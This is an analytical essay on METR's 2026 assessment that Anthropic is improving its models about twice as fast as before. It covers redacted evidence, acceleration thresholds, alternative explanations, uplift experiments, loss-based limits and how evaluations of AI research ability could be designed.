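Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked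 for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore could not test what they can do over long periods of work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. This range is the team's judgment, not a statistical confidence interval. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

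The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes unreleased models, which METR dated from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. The estimated speed-up since October 2025 depends heavily on the method:

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other assumptions, including how difficulty varies across tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
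| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

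It is also unclear whether the trend became steeper or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, without any other change in pace. The unreleased models kept to the faster trend, which makes that explanation much less plausible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a combination of the two and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. With so few models, the index can't distinguish this from a doubling of the slope with no jump.

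METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and the effects of the different causes are additive, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

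### What the public cannot check

Readers can examine the index but not most of the evidence about what caused the speed-up. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

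Anthropic's reason has some merit, since a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could speed up the others. It also suits Anthropic commercially, because the company has trade secrets. But it means readers have to trust METR on the guess of 80%. METR reported other limits on the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capability and safety work before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

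### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra compares METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concludes that Anthropic has already passed the level it calls "dramatic acceleration". Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The comparison is closer than that conclusion suggests. METR's baseline was Anthropic's average pace over 19 months, which included a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI. If that pace was 20% faster than the average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest pace. With a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, no measurement can show whether the company is above or below 2.

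In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the acceleration as less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

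Anthropic's position changed quickly after that. Zinner traces it through the company's filings:

1. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
2. On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
3. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain.
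4. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold on the basis of expected progress.

The last two statements are compatible, because a company can expect its next models to double the pace even if the current one hasn't. Cotra and Anthropic now agree that the company has met the threshold, but Cotra bases this on progress already made, while Anthropic bases it on a forecast. Outsiders can't evaluate the forecast because Anthropic has not disclosed which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

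### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. In Cotra's model, AI capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The two growth rates add up:

g_total = g_algorithms + g_compute

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

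2 + g_compute / g_algorithms

That factor is 3 if compute and algorithms had been improving equally fast, and 2.5 if compute had been growing half as fast as algorithms. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3, because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour L and experimental compute K matter equally, research output is proportional to √(L × K). If K stays on its old path, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour.

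In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12 times on average. Cotra notes the agreement, but it is weak support, since staff voted with emoji reactions and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it can't show that AI did. The same numbers fit a more modest explanation in which AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, which speeds up the whole job only about 1.8 times.

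Davidson draws a narrower conclusion from the assessment. If a doubling came mostly from extra research labour, it would show that a shortage of experimental compute does not stop such gains almost immediately, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

### The rival explanation

The best alternative account comes from a November 2026 comment by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. The comment compares the benchmark trends of individual companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not have the same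 cause as OpenAI's, with reinforcement learning arriving later.

This explains the timing well without relying on redacted evidence. METR partly agrees that factors other than AI probably played a large role at the start. They disagree about why progress was still fast a year later, which METR attributes mostly to AI. The public can't see METR's reasons, so an outsider has good grounds to give nostalgebraist's explanation considerable weight.

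Later data could help to decide between the two explanations. If AI-assisted research produces AI that speeds up research further, Anthropic's pace should keep rising. If the cause was a one-time change in training methods, the pace should stay roughly constant or decline. However, a constant pace could fit either explanation. According to Cotra, ideas get harder to find, so a company might need more and more help from AI just to maintain double its old pace.

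### Google DeepMind and the uplift pilot

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

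If this is right, Google DeepMind had not reached its acceleration threshold in October. That wouldn't contradict METR's finding, because the two companies could differ in their models, staff and use of agents. But both had to explain progress above the trend, and in each case it was a matter of judgment whether to attribute that progress to AI or to other causes. Google DeepMind's account has also become less clear since then. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), The News International reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains.

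An experiment can separate causes better than a trend. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, METR (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

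This figure compares two AI models, while METR's similar-looking estimate for Anthropic compares work with and without AI. The task behind this figure also had a clear score, and faster work on one program does not necessarily make a company's models improve faster.

The design does solve a problem that spoiled an earlier experiment, because everyone in the study gets a model and nobody has to give up AI. Using data from early 2025, METR had found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. It began a follow-up that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that their absence probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. Time was also hard to measure for people who ran several agents at once.

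Active human time is an informative but incomplete measure of slow research ability. An agent that works overnight while its user sleeps adds nothing to the human hours, so the experiment could show a large gain from extended deliberation. Researchers would also have to record the agents' computation to find out how much of the gain came from better thinking and how much from more computation.

### Why code and workdays don't measure discovery

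AI companies often report how much work their agents do. Anthropic reports the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which Tom's Hardware puts at more than 80%. The company's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday.

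Workdays measure effort and lines of code measure output, but neither measures the value of the work. A researcher who discards nine bad ideas and tests a good one may write less code than one who tests all ten. An agent that gets lost for 20 hours adds two and a half workdays to a total like OpenAI's, while an agent that solves the problem in one hour adds an eighth of a workday. In *Into the Unknown*, DeepSeek V4 Pro typically worked more than six times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much worse papers.

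When AI makes work faster, people also choose different tasks. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build a chart tool that would have taken a person 20 hours. The speed-up is twentyfold, but the tool may be worth very little if nobody would have built it by hand. Because speed and value can differ so much, METR asked about them separately in its survey of 349 technical workers. The median estimate of the change in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR gives reasons to doubt even that.

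Counting discoveries would be more direct. In August, METR published a study of whether language models had raised the rate of discovery in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, based on public records. The study predates the Navier–Stokes proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, so such a count needs regular updates. It also has to account for importance, because a hundred small results may matter less than one new method.

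### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of threshold, which Jared Kaplan (2026) summarizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each developer would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

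Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning. For a text of N tokens, the loss (or log-perplexity) is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave every token a probability of 50%, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. At 60% it would be about 0.51.

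Loss is attractive as a limit partly because it changes smoothly, while a benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer could therefore apply a limit before it had a finished product and a commercial reason to release it.

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so it misses the large gains Kaplan has described from that stage. It also doesn't reflect how the model is used after training. A developer could give a finished model a thousand tokens per problem, then later give it a hundred million, along with a persistent memory and 10,000 copies of itself to work with, and its pretraining loss would be the same.

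A limit based on loss alone might encourage companies to develop slow research ability. A company that could not pretrain a stronger model would have a reason to spend on reinforcement learning, scaffolds and longer runs instead. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, which could address this problem if they included tests of long work. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response and supports shared measures, but thinks a complete system would have to compensate for the drawbacks of loss.

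A sudden drop in loss, like the one Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in OpenAI's figures, is also hard to interpret. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop is weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up research. A capability threshold would still apply, since a stronger model carries the same risks whether people or AI systems made it possible.

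Such limits would be hard for companies to share in practice. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which other developers don't have. Companies would need a common sample of text that none of them had trained on, and publishing the sample would make it easy to train on.

### What a threshold for slow research ability would need

A threshold for slow research ability would have to apply to the whole system, including the model, its scaffold, its memory and the computation it may use. It could be defined as the share of new, open-ended research problems on which experts accept the system's work, at a stated budget.

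The test budget should go up to the most the developer would spend on one problem. Otherwise, the system may pass a low-budget test and then do far more in the company's laboratory. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 points to a score, that gap is four such increases, and a test at the public's budget would give a score 20 points too low. Evaluators should therefore report scores across the full range of budgets.

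The acceptable success rate also depends on how many runs the developer can afford. If a run costs $3,000 and succeeds 1% of the time, each success costs about $300,000 on average. That is cheap for an important discovery, provided the developer can recognize it among the failures. A threshold requiring success in half of all runs would miss this system.

Background work has to count towards the computation budget. If a system uses 20 times as much computation for daydreaming as for its visible tasks, which was Gwern's upper guess, its total is 21 times what its visible sessions show. The developer should log every call between sessions, including those that rewrite notes or train the weights. Evaluators could then run the system with and without its background processes, using the same total computation, to see whether those processes help.

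Developers would also need to test again when they change something other than the model. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A rule based on training alone would not require new tests after a change of scaffold or a longer time limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers some agentic systems and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. To keep costs down, a developer could run a small fixed set of problems after each change and repeat the full test only if the results improve.

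Memory is harder to handle because it changes without any decision by the developer. An agent that has kept notes for six months is a different system from the one that passed the test on its first day. Evaluators should test one copy with its accumulated memory and another with an empty memory, and count the stronger result, since bad notes can hide an ability.

Finally, a threshold needs a margin for delay. Suppose the pace of progress suddenly doubles. A company that measures its average pace over the past 12 months will see an increase of 25% after three months, 50% after six, and the full doubling only after a year. This is probably why Anthropic lets expectations count toward its threshold. Long runs, expert grading and putting safeguards in place add further delay.

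If the ability grows with a constant doubling time T and the total delay is d, then to leave enough margin the developer has to act when the measure reaches 2^(−d/T) of the dangerous level. In the table, the assumed deadline for safeguards is when the 50% time horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours, and the assumed doubling time is 3.6 months, which is METR's estimate.

| Delay before safeguards are ready | Horizon at which the developer has to act |
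|---|---|
| 1 month | 138 hours |
| 3 months | 94 hours |
| 6 months | 53 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours |

A developer that needs a year to prepare should have acted before public models reached time horizons of 27 hours in November, while one that needs six months has until about March 2027. A time horizon of one working month is only an example of a dangerous level, and time horizons are an imperfect guide to open-ended research, but delay has the same effect on any measure that grows this way. A wide safety margin also leads to more false alarms, so a developer might start with less disruptive steps, such as tighter security and more frequent tests, and halt only on stronger evidence.

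Anthropic has so far responded mostly with plans and further study. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications" of meeting its threshold. Its policy also recommends industry-wide measures that are stricter than its own plans, but it has declined to commit to following them on its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes separate work on rules for the speed of research. On November 30, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.
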